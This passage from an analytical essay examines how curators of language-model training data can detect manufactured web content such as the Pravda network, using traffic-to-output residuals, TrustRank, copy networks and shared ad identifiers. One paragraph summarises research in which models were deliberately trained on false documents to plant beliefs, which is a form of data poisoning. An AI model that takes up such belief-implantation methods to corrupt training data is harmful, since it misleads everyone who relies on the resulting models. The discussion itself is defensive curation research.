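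Many pages will be new to the archive, with no earlier copy to compare them against. Where earlier copies exist, most differences will be honest corrections, new prices or updated lists of headlines, so it makes more sense to hold back the added passage than to reject the whole page.

Waiting can also give a site's own moderators time to act. Many datasets copy Wikipedia from periodic snapshots. Carlini and colleagues estimated that holding a snapshot for a day instead of five minutes, and then applying the editors' corrections, would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. A web curator could similarly accept a new passage only after it has appeared in two successive captures. This would make the corpus less current, and it would not help with abandoned blogs, where a planted comment can stay up for years.

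### Separating comments from the article

A page's HTML usually marks where the comments begin, and a few publishing systems produce most of that markup. WordPress alone accounts for 85.2% of the pages on which Graf and colleagues detected comments, so rules for WordPress would cover most of those pages.

For each page, the curator's software would find the block that holds the comments, move it to a separate record, and note whether the comment form lets people post without an account. It would then extract the article from the rest of the page. The software needs the HTML for this, because a plain-text version may run the article and the comments together.

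The curator can then discard the comments or filter them separately. Separate filtering would require a planted comment to pass the filters without the text of the article around it. A two-sentence comment, for example, would fail C4's five-sentence minimum.

Discarding all text written by visitors would be a mistake, however. Forums and question-and-answer sites are made up almost entirely of it, and DCLM's developers used popular Reddit posts as examples of good writing. A curator needs separate rules for comments under an article and for sites where visitors' posts are the main content.

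Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages with open comment forms. That would be simpler, but it would penalise the gardener's article for having a form that nobody has abused. Separating the comments seems fairer and removes more of the risk.

### Which sites let crawlers in

A curator can judge the provenance only of pages that a crawler has collected, and publishers increasingly decide which pages those are. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. In May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable sites that had such a file disallowed at least one AI crawler from the entire site, up from 23% in September 2023. Among misinformation sites with the file, 9.1% did so in May 2025.

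Common Crawl's crawler matters most for open corpora. By May 2025, 48.3% of the reputable sites and 3.1% of the misinformation sites excluded it. If it obeys all these exclusions, the ratio of misinformation sites to reputable ones is almost twice as high among the sites it can visit as among all the sites.

An earlier audit by Longpre and colleagues supports this. They examined the sites that supply the most text to three large corpora. In April 2024, nearly 45% of the news text came from sites that fully excluded at least one AI organisation's crawler, up from 3% a year before. The researchers warn that crawls may shift from news and forums towards company websites and online shops. But a site that excludes one crawler may still allow others. Among C4's largest sources, sites supplying 25.9% of the text excluded OpenAI, and sites supplying 13.3% excluded Common Crawl. Across each full corpus,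 including the many small sites, only 5% to 7% of the text had any such restriction.

This is good evidence that established publishers are withdrawing, but much weaker evidence that manufactured content is replacing theirs. Both studies examined what sites request of crawlers, and neither measured how the contents of a corpus changed as a result. Sites can also refuse a crawler outright, whatever their robots.txt file contains. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused them. Under another Anthropic name, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%, so reputable sites still refused more often in that test.

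Most misinformation sites also want human readers, and many may never have thought about crawlers. About a quarter had no robots.txt file. The clearest example of a site that seems to invite crawlers is the Pravda network's English-language site. DFRLab attributes the growing number of archived pages from it partly to its robots.txt file and sitemap, though honest sites publish sitemaps too.

The tilt is probably greatest for recent events, because older newspaper articles remain in earlier crawls, though a developer can pay a publisher for access to new ones. Reposted copies may cause trouble sooner, because if a newspaper excludes Common Crawl but a site that reposts its articles does not, the corpus receives the articles only from the reposting site, labelled with the wrong publisher.

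### Showing the model the source

A developer can keep a text of doubtful provenance and show the model where it came from, which is less drastic than removing it. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, placed a domain name such as en.wikipedia.org before each document for the first 90% of training. The model could read the name but was trained to predict only the document. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the finished model would also work without them.

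A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained in this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. An ordinary model scored 55.7% after the same amount of training and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Putting a site's address before each question also affected the finished model's score. On a set of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan.

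Later work has confirmed part of this. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the gain with the same training schedule, but did get one by mixing labelled and unlabelled documents throughout, using full web addresses as labels. Their model needed 40% less training text to match an ordinary one, but only on tests that gave it five worked examples before each question. Without examples, the two averages were 46.9% and 46.7%. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), a study of artificial languages, likewise found that labels help only when the prompt is long enough to reveal what kind of text it belongs to.

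In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that labelling texts with a finely graded quality score sped up training about as much as labelling them with their addresses, while a score with only three levels didn't help. Combining addresses with fine scores gave no lasting benefit. At least one large open model now uses labels in training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes putting the content type, language, domain and source before each training text.

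These studies mostly measured how efficiently a model learns. Curators would also like to know whether labels make a model rely less on unreliable sites, but the evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that labels still worked when meaningless codes replaced the domain names, and concluded that a label's main role is to group documents from the same source. The model would then have to learn for itself which groups are reliable.

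Small experiments suggest that a language model can learn, to some extent, to rely more on text from reliable sources. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained a model on statements about which historical figure an invented name stood for. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags, one used only for statements that agreed with other training text and the other only for statements that contradicted it. The researchers then trained the model on new tagged statements that no other training text confirmed or contradicted, and it made more use of those with the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant.

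In one of the tests, however, statements with a tag new to the model had even more influence than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. If large models behave the same way, a label would offer little protection against a newly created site.

Marking the good sources may work better. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), seven eighths of the training text was junk, and the model retained much less of the useful text than it would have without the junk. Putting one special token before every useful document recovered much of the loss. But this method requires knowing which documents are useful, which is the curator's original problem.

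Labelling a document as false does not reliably stop a model from learning its claims. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on false documents, some of which began with a notice that they were synthetic and meant to make the model believe something false. The models recognised the notice when asked about it, but training on the documents still changed their beliefs, and the notice weakened the effect only for egregious falsehoods. Labels therefore seem worthwhile for text that a curator would include anyway, but they don't make it safe to include a site known to be fake.

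### Sources that provenance misjudges

RT would pass almost any test of provenance, because its domain is old, its owner is publicly known, and it could sign every article. Provenance doesn't show whether the articles are true, but it identifies the source, so a curator can decide how much of it to include. This works only while the text stays on the outlet's own site, and most of the Chinese state media text that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX was on other sites. When a state broadcaster pays for a press release, a curator who checks the site finds the distribution service, and the broadcaster's name appears only on the page itself.

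False text on a trusted site causes the opposite problem, because the site's good record makes the curator less likely to check the text. It might be a paid article, a visitor's comment or the gardener's own mistake about a dose. Models can be misled in a similar way. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) tests how far a fact-checking model's verdicts depend on source labels by altering the labels it saw for 1,584 claims. Standard reinforcement learning made an 8-billion-parameter model rely more on the labels, although they were not part of the reward. Checking individual passages would catch some planted text, but not an error by the site's owner.

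Honest new sites have no history, so a rule against young domains can remove more honest sites than manufactured ones. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 1% of sites are manufactured, and that 60% of those are less than a year old, compared with 15% of honest sites. Out of 10,000 sites, the rule would remove 60 manufactured sites and 1,485 honest ones, or about 25 honest sites for each manufactured one. It would also miss the other 40 manufactured sites, including any on old domains bought for the purpose. Whenever manufactured sites are rare enough, honest sites will outnumber them among young domains.

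Dolma 3's developers repeat pages that score highly. A curator who does the same could include a new site's pages only once and wait for later crawls before repeating them. That would limit the damage from a fake site without excluding a retired botanist who started writing last month. For the first few months, though, the botanist's registration record will look just like a spammer's, so the curator will have to judge the two sites by what they publish and who reads it.

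## Comparing how much a site publishes with how many people read it

A curator can compare the number of new pages a site publishes in a month with the number of visits people make to it that month. The spammer's domain may be as young as the retired botanist's, but the botanist adds a few pages a month and the spammer may add thousands. The curator also needs the number of visits because a national newspaper adds thousands of pages too, but has millions of readers. Comparing the two numbers gives the curator a way to calculate whether a site meets the second condition in the definition of manufactured content, that human readers don't explain how much of it there is.

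### From a ratio to a residual

The simplest measure is visits per new page, but it makes almost every small site look suspicious. A site with a thousand times as many readers as another publishes fewer than a thousand times as many articles, so it gets more visits per article.

A fairer test predicts how much a site would normally publish, given its traffic, and measures how far the site exceeds the prediction. The curator takes a group of sites of the same kind and in the same language, such as English-language news sites, and fits the line

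log *E* = *a* + *b* log *T*

Here *T* is the number of visits in a month, *E* is the expected number of new pages, and *a* and *b* are constants that the curator estimates from the group. If the site published *V* pages, its residual is log *V* − log *E*. With logarithms to base 10, a residual of 0 means the site published as many pages as expected, 1 means ten times as many, and 2 means a hundred times as many.

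To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.5, so expected output is the square root of the number of visits. The four sites below are also invented.

| Site | Visits in a month | New pages | Visits per new page | Expected pages | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper | 64,000,000 | 10,000 | 6,400 | 8,000 | +0.1 |
| Town newspaper | 40,000 | 160 | 250 | 200 | −0.1 |
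| Parish news site | 900 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.0 |
| Automated site | 640,000 | 16,000 | 40 | 800 | +1.3 |

The parish site gets fewer visits per page than the automated one, but the residual shows that it is typical for its size. The automated site publishes twenty times as much as its traffic would predict.

If the residuals of honest sites followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, about 0.6% of them would exceed 1. Real sites probably vary more irregularly, so a curator should set the threshold by looking at a sample of them. The fitting method should also give little weight to extreme sites. Otherwise, any manufactured sites in the group will raise the line and look more normal as a result.

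Comparing a site with others in the same language is safer than adjusting its traffic for the language's number of speakers. In May 2026, the Finnish tabloid *Iltalehti* had 69.5 million visits and *Le Monde* had 70 million, according to Press Gazette, although French has many times more speakers than Finnish.

### How much the Pravda network publishes

The Pravda network is the best-documented example of enormous output with few readers, but the most quoted statistic about it is wrong. NewsGuard wrote that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. That number is an estimate from the American Sunlight Project, whose researchers counted what ten of the network's 97 sites published in 48 hours in January and February 2025. They then scaled the average, 213.4 articles per site, up to the whole network and a full year.

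One Serbian-language site supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in this sample. Without it, the same method gives an estimate of about 2 million articles a year. But the sample also happened to leave out some of the busiest sites. The one aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together, so the researchers thought their estimate was too low.

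The Finnish company CheckFirst has since collected the articles themselves. Its *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) reports 15,046,455 articles between June 2023 and October 28, 2026, including 6.8 million from 2025 and 5.2 million from 2026. That leaves about 3 million for all of 2023 and 2024, so the network probably published fewer than 3.6 million in 2024, though CheckFirst's count excludes suspected duplicates. Output then rose sharply, to an average of about 18,600 articles a day in 2025, with a peak of 28,497 on May 15. The network was still publishing around 18,000 a day in October 2026.

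Other counts differ because researchers define and collect the network differently. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) reports 87 sites and more than 5.8 million articles, but CheckFirst's data imply far more articles by the same date. CheckFirst says its earlier collection missed articles, and other researchers may have relied on it. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes more than 150 websites, while CheckFirst counts 88. Redirects could explain much of this gap, since the American Sunlight Project found that 182 addresses led to only 97 distinct sites.

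Counting pages in a crawl archive greatly underestimates how much a site publishes. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* counted 257,800 articles on the main English-language site by April 2025, but Common Crawl held only about 40,000 pages from it that November. CheckFirst obtained its data from the interface that the sites' pages use to load articles. For most sites, a sitemap or news feed would be an easier source.

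### How few people read it

The earliest audience figures come from *Portal Kombat* (2024), by VIGINUM, the French government service that monitors foreign digital interference. VIGINUM estimated visits to five of the network's sites in November 2023, ranging from 10,700 for the French site to 55,000 for the Spanish one. According to the American Sunlight Project, the newer American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average.

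The network has hardly any followers on social media either. The American Sunlight Project found Telegram channels for 67 of the sites, with a median of eight subscribers, and only eight had more than 30. Twelve working accounts on X had between 18 and 57 followers, and all of them followed one another.

None of these reports gives visits and new articles for the same site in the same month. The American site's visit figure is from December, and its article count is from late January. VIGINUM counted 152,464 articles on its five sites between June and September 2023, but its visit figures are for November. Dividing one figure by the other would therefore give a ratio that doesn't describe any actual month.

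A curator can still make a rough check by assuming that the American site's traffic grew a hundredfold by January, to 95,500 visits. The invented line above would then predict about 309 new articles for the month, but the site published more than eleven times that many in two days. CheckFirst publishes its counts for each site as open data, so anyone with monthly traffic estimates could calculate proper residuals.

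### Few readers by choice or by failure

Low readership doesn't show whether a publisher wanted readers. The American Sunlight Project argues that the Pravda network didn't want them, and points out that the network's sites are hard to use, while RT's website has clear layouts and working search. The network's translations are also careless. VIGINUM found an article that called Catherine Colonna, then the French foreign minister, "The Column".

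VIGINUM thought the network was trying to reach a wide audience, partly through search engine optimisation. In its tests, the French site did not appear among the first results for broad searches such as "France Ukraine", but it came top of Google's results for "leader palestine syndicate". VIGINUM also traced related sites back to 2013, long before chatbots could have been their target. The operators may have first sought human readers and kept publishing after finding few.

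Publishers who write for people have little reason to continue without readers, so the longer a site with few readers keeps publishing, the less likely it is that the site is simply failing to attract them. A large residual that persists for two years is much stronger evidence that a site isn't written for people than one from a single month. The Pravda network published more in 2025 than in the previous year and a half, and it continued after the European Union sanctioned the company behind it that July.

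Even an accurate count of visits to the sites would understate how many people encounter the articles, because other websites link to them and social media accounts repost them.

### Where traffic figures come from

Only a site's owner has a full record of its visits. Outsiders have to use less direct sources:

- **Popularity rankings** put sites in order without giving the number of visitors. Some count requests to look up a site's address, which software makes as well as people.
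- **Browser panels** record what a sample of people visit, often through an extension or app they have installed, and scale the results up.
- **Commercial estimates** combine several kinds of data in a statistical model. The figures from VIGINUM and the American Sunlight Project come from Similarweb, the best-known provider.

Similarweb (2026) labels its figures as estimates and invites site owners to verify them by connecting their Google Analytics accounts, which a publisher with something to hide is unlikely to do.

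Panels are especially poor at measuring small sites. Suppose a panel records one in every thousand visits. A site with a million visits will appear in it about 1,000 times, with a random error of around 3%. A site with 955 visits will appear about once on average. There is a 38% chance that the panel records none of them, and a 25% chance that it records two or more, which would make the estimate at least twice the true number. Real panels may also include very few people in some countries, and a statistical model can only partly correct for this.

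Such small audience figures are easy to misreport. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* cites NewsGuard's figure of 955 unique visitors a month for pravda-en.com, an English-language address. The American Sunlight Project gives the same number as total visits to a different site. This could be a coincidence, but one of the two reports may well have attached the figure to the wrong site.

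Changes of web address also distort traffic data. Press Gazette reported that the *Daily Mail*'s traffic rose by 8.5% in a month, probably because of its move to dailymail.com. The Pravda network has moved its sites several times, so a curator who looks up a site's old address may find almost no visits.

Large errors in visit counts have a limited effect on the residual because it uses logarithms. With *b* at 0.5, a tenfold error in visits changes the residual by only 0.5. If a service gives no figure for sites with fewer than 5,000 visits, the curator can assume 5,000 for those sites. The line then predicts about 71 new pages, and a site that published 20,000 would still have a residual of 2.45. Curators can therefore use poor traffic data to identify extreme cases, but not to judge a site close to the threshold.

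One month can also be unrepresentative. NepYork, which covers New York City's Nepali community, had about 20,000 visits a month before its traffic jumped in October 2025, according to *ICE activity is pushing readers to nonprofit news sites*. Averaging over six months or a year would make the measure more stable.

### Honest sites that would raise an alarm

Some useful sites publish a great deal that hardly anyone reads. A court may have to publish every judgment, even those that interest only the parties. Scientific databases have a page for each specimen or protein, and library catalogues have one for each book. Software documentation often has a page for every function in every version of a program.

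Comparing these sites with others of the same kind removes most false alarms. Suppose a library catalogue adds 5,000 records in a month and has 3,000 visits. The line for news sites predicts 55 new pages, so the catalogue's residual is almost 2. If other catalogues with similar traffic add about 4,000 records, its residual compared with them is only 0.1.

This makes the choice of comparison group very important, and a publisher could exploit it. The forty thousand clover pages that differ only in the name of the town might pass as a directory of local services. One check is whether something outside the site determines the number of pages. A court that publishes 400 judgments has decided 400 cases, and a catalogue's records correspond to books on shelves, but nothing similar explains forty thousand copies of the same gardening advice.

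Newspapers in small languages are harder to judge, because a dozen news sites are too few to fit a reliable line. A curator could take *b* from a larger language and use the dozen sites only to estimate *a*. Even then, a small newspaper that fills its pages with translated agency reports might have a high residual.

Someone who reads the language can often settle such cases. When the American Sunlight Project examined the Pravda site in Basque, it found no sign of content specific to Basque communities. A real Basque newspaper would cover local councils and football clubs, even if it also ran a lot of agency news.

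### Output spread across many sites

A network can also stay below the threshold by dividing its pages among many sites. Half of the ten Pravda sites in the American Sunlight Project's sample published fewer than 15 articles a day. The Guinea-Bissau site published three in 48 hours, which would be unremarkable for a local newspaper.

Adding the sites together solves this. Suppose a network has 100 sites, each with 400 visits and 100 new pages a month. The line predicts 20 pages for each site, so each has a residual of 0.7, which falls below a threshold of 1. Together they have 40,000 visits and 10,000 new pages. The line predicts 200 pages for a single site with that much traffic, so the combined residual is 1.7. In general, combining *n* similar sites raises the residual by (1 − *b*) log *n*.

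The same arithmetic would raise the residual of 100 unrelated blogs, so a curator needs evidence that sites are connected before combining them. VIGINUM linked its five sites through a shared server address, identical page structure and nearly simultaneous registration. Most of the network's sites now share the domain news-pravda.com, so grouping pages by registered domain would combine them. But it would also combine every blog on a hosting service that gives each customer a subdomain. Local newspapers in a chain do have a common owner, so a curator should compare each chain with other chains.

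### Readers who no longer click

When a chatbot answers from a page, the user may have no reason to visit the page. If honest publishers lose readers this way but keep publishing, their residuals will rise.

Traffic to large news sites has been falling. Media Confidential's *March* (2026) reports Similarweb estimates for the 50 largest in the United States. In March 2026, 36 of them had fewer visits than in March 2025, and 29 of those had lost at least a tenth, even though a conflict with Iran had raised traffic since February. The figures don't show how much of the decline is due to chatbots, since readers could also have moved to social media or lost interest in the news. They also don't cover small sites, for which the measure is already least reliable.

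A moderate decline in visits would have little effect on the test. With *b* at 0.5, losing 30% of its visits raises a site's residual by less than 0.1, and if every site in the group loses the same share, refitting the line removes that increase. Uneven losses are a bigger problem. The gardening site answers questions that a chatbot can answer just as easily, so it might lose 90% of its visits while the local newspaper loses few. The gardening site's residual would then rise by 0.5, which could push an honest but prolific site over the threshold. Curators should therefore refit the line often and avoid grouping advice sites with newspapers.

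Eventually, visits may stop being a good measure of whether a text serves people. Someone who asks a chatbot about clover and gets the gardener's advice has benefited from the page without visiting it. It would help to know how often chatbots fetch a page to answer a person's question, but only the site's owner and the chatbot companies have those numbers. The numbers would also be ambiguous, because many pages are manufactured so that chatbots will fetch them.

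### Faked visits

Publishers can fake visits with software or pay others to do it. Under the invented line, the automated site with 16,000 new pages would need 2.56 million visits a month, four times its actual traffic, to bring its residual down to 1. It would need 256 million to look completely typical. The cost of faking visits therefore rises steeply with the number of pages published, but a publisher who only needs to get under the threshold may be able to afford it.

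Fake visits appear in a site's own analytics and can raise its position in rankings based on address lookups, but they are less likely to appear in a panel of real people's browsers. A curator can compare two sources of traffic data that work differently and distrust the traffic if they disagree widely. A curator can also look for signs of an audience elsewhere. A million visits a month with only eight Telegram subscribers is a reason to investigate, though some honest sites neglect social media.

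### What a proper test would need

The pipelines behind C4, FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma 3 do not compare a site's output with its readership. This comparison is therefore still a proposal, and its error rate has not been measured. The calculations above show only how it would work if sites followed the assumed line.

A curator could test this comparison by fitting lines to real data for several kinds of site, calculating residuals for a large random sample, and having people check the flagged sites and some of the unflagged ones. CheckFirst's counts could supply known positives, but a high success rate on the Pravda network would prove little, because its huge output and tiny audience helped draw investigators to it. A fairer test would include manufactured sites that investigators found by other means, such as shared ownership or leaked documents.

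## Network analysis of websites

The best evidence that several sites belong to one network is in the connections between them. A curator can map three kinds of connection:

| Network | Two sites are connected if | Signs of coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Links | One links to the other | Many obscure sites link to the same target, and few established sites do |
| Copied text | One publishes a text that the other published earlier | The same group of sites repeats the same source, day after day, within minutes |
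| Shared infrastructure | They have the same owner, server or tracking code | Sites that claim to be unrelated use the same account |

### Link farms and TrustRank

Link-based scores such as PageRank rank sites higher when they attract links, so some people build link farms, large sets of sites that exist to link to a target. A farm is hard to recognise from its pattern of links. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) point out that sites which link to each other repeatedly may have a useful relationship, as crystallography journals do.

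Their method, TrustRank, starts from sites that a person has vetted and passes trust along their links. It relies on the observation that good sites seldom link to bad ones. Bad sites often link to good ones, but that earns them nothing, because trust travels only in the direction of the link. The trust score of a site *p* is

*t*(*p*) = α × Σ *t*(*q*)/ω(*q*) + (1 − α) × *d*(*p*)

The sum covers every site *q* that links to *p*. Each site *q* divides its trust equally among the ω(*q*) sites it links to. The starting share *d*(*p*) is zero for unvetted sites, and the vetted sites split a total of 1 equally. The damping factor α, usually 0.85, makes trust fade with distance, because a site five links away from a vetted site is less likely to be trustworthy than one the vetted site links to directly. A computer applies the formula about 20 times, until the ranking of the sites settles. PageRank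 uses the same formula but gives every site an equal starting share.

This example uses five invented sites. A botanic garden, the only vetted site, links to a gardening site and a gardening club. The gardening site also links to the club. The owner of a weedkiller shop has set up a helper site, and the shop and helper site link only to each other. Then a stranger posts a link to the shop in a comment on the gardening site.

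| Site | PageRank before | Trust before | PageRank after | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botanic garden | 0.030 | 0.150 | 0.030 | 0.150 |
| Gardening site | 0.043 | 0.064 | 0.043 | 0.064 |
| Gardening club | 0.079 | 0.118 | 0.061 | 0.091 |
| Weedkiller shop | 0.200 | 0 | 0.265 | 0.098 |
| Helper site | 0.200 | 0 | 0.256 | 0.083 |

Before the comment, the shop and its helper have the highest PageRank because they pass their scores back and forth, but their trust scores are zero. The club receives half of the garden's trust score of 0.150 and all of the gardening site's 0.064, which comes to 0.118 after damping.

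After the comment, the shop has more trust than the site that linked to it, because trust also circulates between the shop and its helper. But the shop's trust is still suspiciously low for its popularity, at about 0.4 times its PageRank, compared with 1.5 times for the gardening site and the club. A curator should therefore look for sites with little trust relative to their popularity, and not rely on the trust score alone.

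Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine's index of August 2003. They looked for starting sites whose links led to many others, but spammers dominated the top of the resulting list, partly because some had copied an entire web directory. The researchers kept only sites that major directories listed, checked 1,250 of them, and accepted 178, each run by an identifiable organisation such as a university or a government body.

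They then ranked all the sites by trust, divided the ranking into 20 bands, and checked a sample by hand. The top five bands contained almost no spam, whereas nearly 20% of the sites in the second-highest PageRank band were spam. Further down, TrustRank was much less useful. The top ten bands included only 55% of the good sites in the sample, and 86% of the sites in those bands were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample.

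More than a third of the 31 million sites had no links from other sites, so they had a trust score of zero whether they were good or bad. The retired botanist's new site would also score zero until someone linked to it. This is a minor problem for a search engine, because such sites rarely appear near the top of its results. It is a bigger problem for a training corpus, which draws on obscure sites as readily as famous ones.

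### Honest sites that link to the Pravda network

People who run good sites link to bad ones more often than TrustRank's designers might have hoped. ISD searched for links to the Pravda network from July 2024 to July 2025 and found them on 919 outside sites. Its analysts then read one linking page from each of the 303 sites that published in English:

- 81% treated the Pravda article as a credible source.
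- 11% mentioned that it was Russian, but not that it came from an influence operation.
- 3% explained what the network was.
- 5% had the link in a peripheral place, such as a comment section.

The sample includes only sites that linked to Pravda, so the 81% doesn't measure how often journalists in general are fooled. But it includes many sites that a curator might choose as starting points. Thirty-four sites with more than a million visits a month, among them *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes*, presented a Pravda article as reliable. Wikipedia is another likely starting point, and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that 922 entries in Russian Wikipedia relied on Pravda sources.

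Each of these links passes on little trust, because a large newspaper links to many sites. However, the AltaVista experiment counted all links from one site to another as a single link, so one careless citation in an article counts as much as a thousand deliberate ones. Even a little trust would also put Pravda ahead of the botanist, who has none.

ISD notes that search engines treat a link as a sign of trust even when the linking page refutes its target. Marking down every site that links to Pravda would penalise NewsGuard, the only site with over a million monthly visits that put its link in proper context. *SiNMULI* (2026), which describes a method for finding malicious web addresses, treats each link as positive or negative. Labelling links this way would stop the 3% of pages that explained the network from counting as endorsements, but the 81% would still count because their writers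 meant to endorse what they linked to.

### Learning from the whole web graph

Newer methods use labelled examples to learn which link patterns go with unreliable sites. In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) turned Common Crawl's archives into monthly maps, each covering 45 to 51 million domains and more than a billion links. They trained models to predict experts' ratings of news sites on a scale from 0 to 1. On the December 2024 map, guessing the average rating every time gave an average error of 0.167. A model using only links had an error of 0.128, one using only text had 0.118, and one using both had 0.111. Combining three months of data reduced the error to 0.107. For news sites, adding links to text therefore improved predictions only slightly.

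The same researchers report a better result for sorting domains into credible and not credible. A model using only links was right 68.9% of the time, the best text-only model 72.8%, and a model using both 83.6%, rising to 85% with three months of data. But about 98% of the labelled domains came from phishing collections, which contain both legitimate sites and sites that imitate real services to steal passwords. A model trained only on the misinformation labels scored 47.1% on the full test set, slightly worse than always giving the same answer. Since most of that test set was phishing data, the low score mainly shows that detecting misinformation and detecting phishing are different problems. The results therefore give little reason to expect 85% accuracy on propaganda sites or content farms.

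Link patterns also went out of date quickly. A links-only model trained on October's map scored 73.0% on that map but 47.5% on November's. A model that also used text hardly declined. Kondrup and colleagues think the changing web graph probably caused the links-only model's drop, since only 19% of the links appeared in all three monthly maps. Some of that turnover may come from the crawler visiting different pages each month rather than from site owners changing their links. Either way, a curator would have to retrain a links-only model for every crawl.

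A network of websites can be built from people's sharing habits instead of links. In *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection*, Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) studied 6,106 news sites whose articles people had posted in 24,658 Telegram chats. They connected two sites if the same chats shared both more often than expected from the sites' popularity and the chats' activity. A model that classified sites as reliable, questionable or unreliable was right 63% of the time with the network and text features, and 55% with the text features alone. It recognised 101 of 171 unreliable sites. The method can only rate sites that people share, which excludes the emptiest sites built for crawlers.

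### Adapting the test for citation stacking

A curator could also look for sites that get a suspicious share of their links from one source, much as some journals get their citations. CIDRE, a method for detecting such journals, would be a poor choice because it drops large donors, and a large host may be the one supplying a small site's links. Mohasel Arjomandi's version, which considers only recipients, should suit the web better.

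Suppose a blog-hosting company supplies 10% of all links to gardening sites. If 400 pages link to a weedkiller shop, about 40 of them should be on that host. If 300 of them are, the host supplies three quarters of the shop's links, even though these are a negligible share of the host's millions of links. The expected count of 40 comes from a null model that accounts for topic and size.

The test would need some changes for hyperlinks. A link in a page footer may appear on every page of a site, so the curator should count it once. The web also has no equivalent of the two-year window that makes citations valuable to a journal. The nearest substitute would be links that are new since the last crawl, but some will look new only because the crawler missed the page before.

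Automatic links on the web resemble the SHELXL citations. In the AltaVista sample, Gyöngyi and colleagues set aside 37 organisations whose links were mostly automatic, such as "site hosted by", and 13 sites that ranked highly only because banner adverts linked to them. All 50 were legitimate, but a test for excessive links could easily flag them. Without a list of confirmed cases, it would again be difficult to measure how often that happened.

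### Who copies whom

Sites that never link to each other may still publish the same articles. Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019), in *Different Spirals of Sameness*, mapped copying among 194 news sources over ten months of 2018, using 713,000 articles:

1. They compared articles published within five days of each other by the words they used, giving rare words more weight, and kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.85 out of 1. Such articles are nearly identical.
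2. They put each pair in order of publication and drew an arrow from the earlier article to the later one.
3. If an article matched several earlier ones, they kept only the arrow from the most similar, or from the oldest if there was a tie.
4. They counted the arrows between each pair of sources and looked for groups with more internal copying than their totals would predict.

Of the 194 sources, 160 had copied an article or had one copied. An earlier study, *An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers* (2018), found the same for 67 of 92 sources. Copying is therefore normal, so evidence of coordination has to come from the pattern of copying. The sources formed five groups, including mainstream American outlets, mainstream British outlets, and a group that combined Russian state media with conspiracy sites.

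*Tell Me Who Your Friends Are* (2021) proposes using these groups to judge unfamiliar sites, since a site that copies from a well-known conspiracy site is probably one too. A curator should judge a site by what it copies, not by who copies it. *The New York Times* was grouped with right-wing and conspiracy sites because they copied its articles, although it copied none of theirs. Even so, a bad site can look more reputable by copying respectable news. A right-wing blog named Trump Times was grouped with mainstream American outlets because it copied only from Fox News.

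It is hard to establish which site published an article first. *Sampling the News Producers* (2018) warns that when several sites run the same agency report, the arrows may point to sites that ran it early as well as to the agency. Publishers also set their own timestamps and can backdate them. A monthly crawl can't show the order of articles published minutes apart, so Horne and colleagues collected news feeds twice a day.

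When curators of training data remove duplicates, they already do much of the work needed to map copying between websites. If their software also recorded which sites held the copies before deleting them, curators would have most of that map with little extra work.

The network would still need a null model, because two sites that each publish hundreds of agency reports a day will share many of them by chance. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) apply one to social media accounts in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*. They compare the overlap between two accounts with the overlap expected if the same posts, hashtags and links were redistributed at random, keeping each account as active and each item about as popular as before. In data from a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. Chance would produce a similarity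 that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the very active pair.

Silva and colleagues tried the method on nine known operations. Their best version ranked a participating account above an ordinary one about 75% of the time on average, where random ordering would score 50%. Results ranged from 100% for a Venezuelan operation to 34% for an Iranian one. The researchers tested accounts, not websites, but a curator should probably expect results to vary as widely between networks of websites.

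### Shared owners, servers and tracking codes

Registration records, server addresses, and the codes that sites carry for advertising and visitor statistics can connect sites whose pages have nothing in common. Google, for example, gives each advertising account an identifier, which the owner has to put in the page's code to get paid. If two supposedly independent sites carry the same identifier, the adverts on both earn money for the same account.

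Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Google's Publisher-specific IDs to Detect Website Administration*, tried to load the home pages of 962,000 popular websites and found at least one Google identifier on 525,493. They connected sites that shared identifiers, giving more weight to connections with more identifiers in common. Some of the resulting groups initially contained thousands of sites, because intermediaries that manage adverts for unrelated publishers put their own identifier on every customer's pages. The researchers then excluded the intermediaries and kept only the strongest 5% of connections, which left 2,369 groups containing about 11,000 sites. Of these groups, 61% were pairs.

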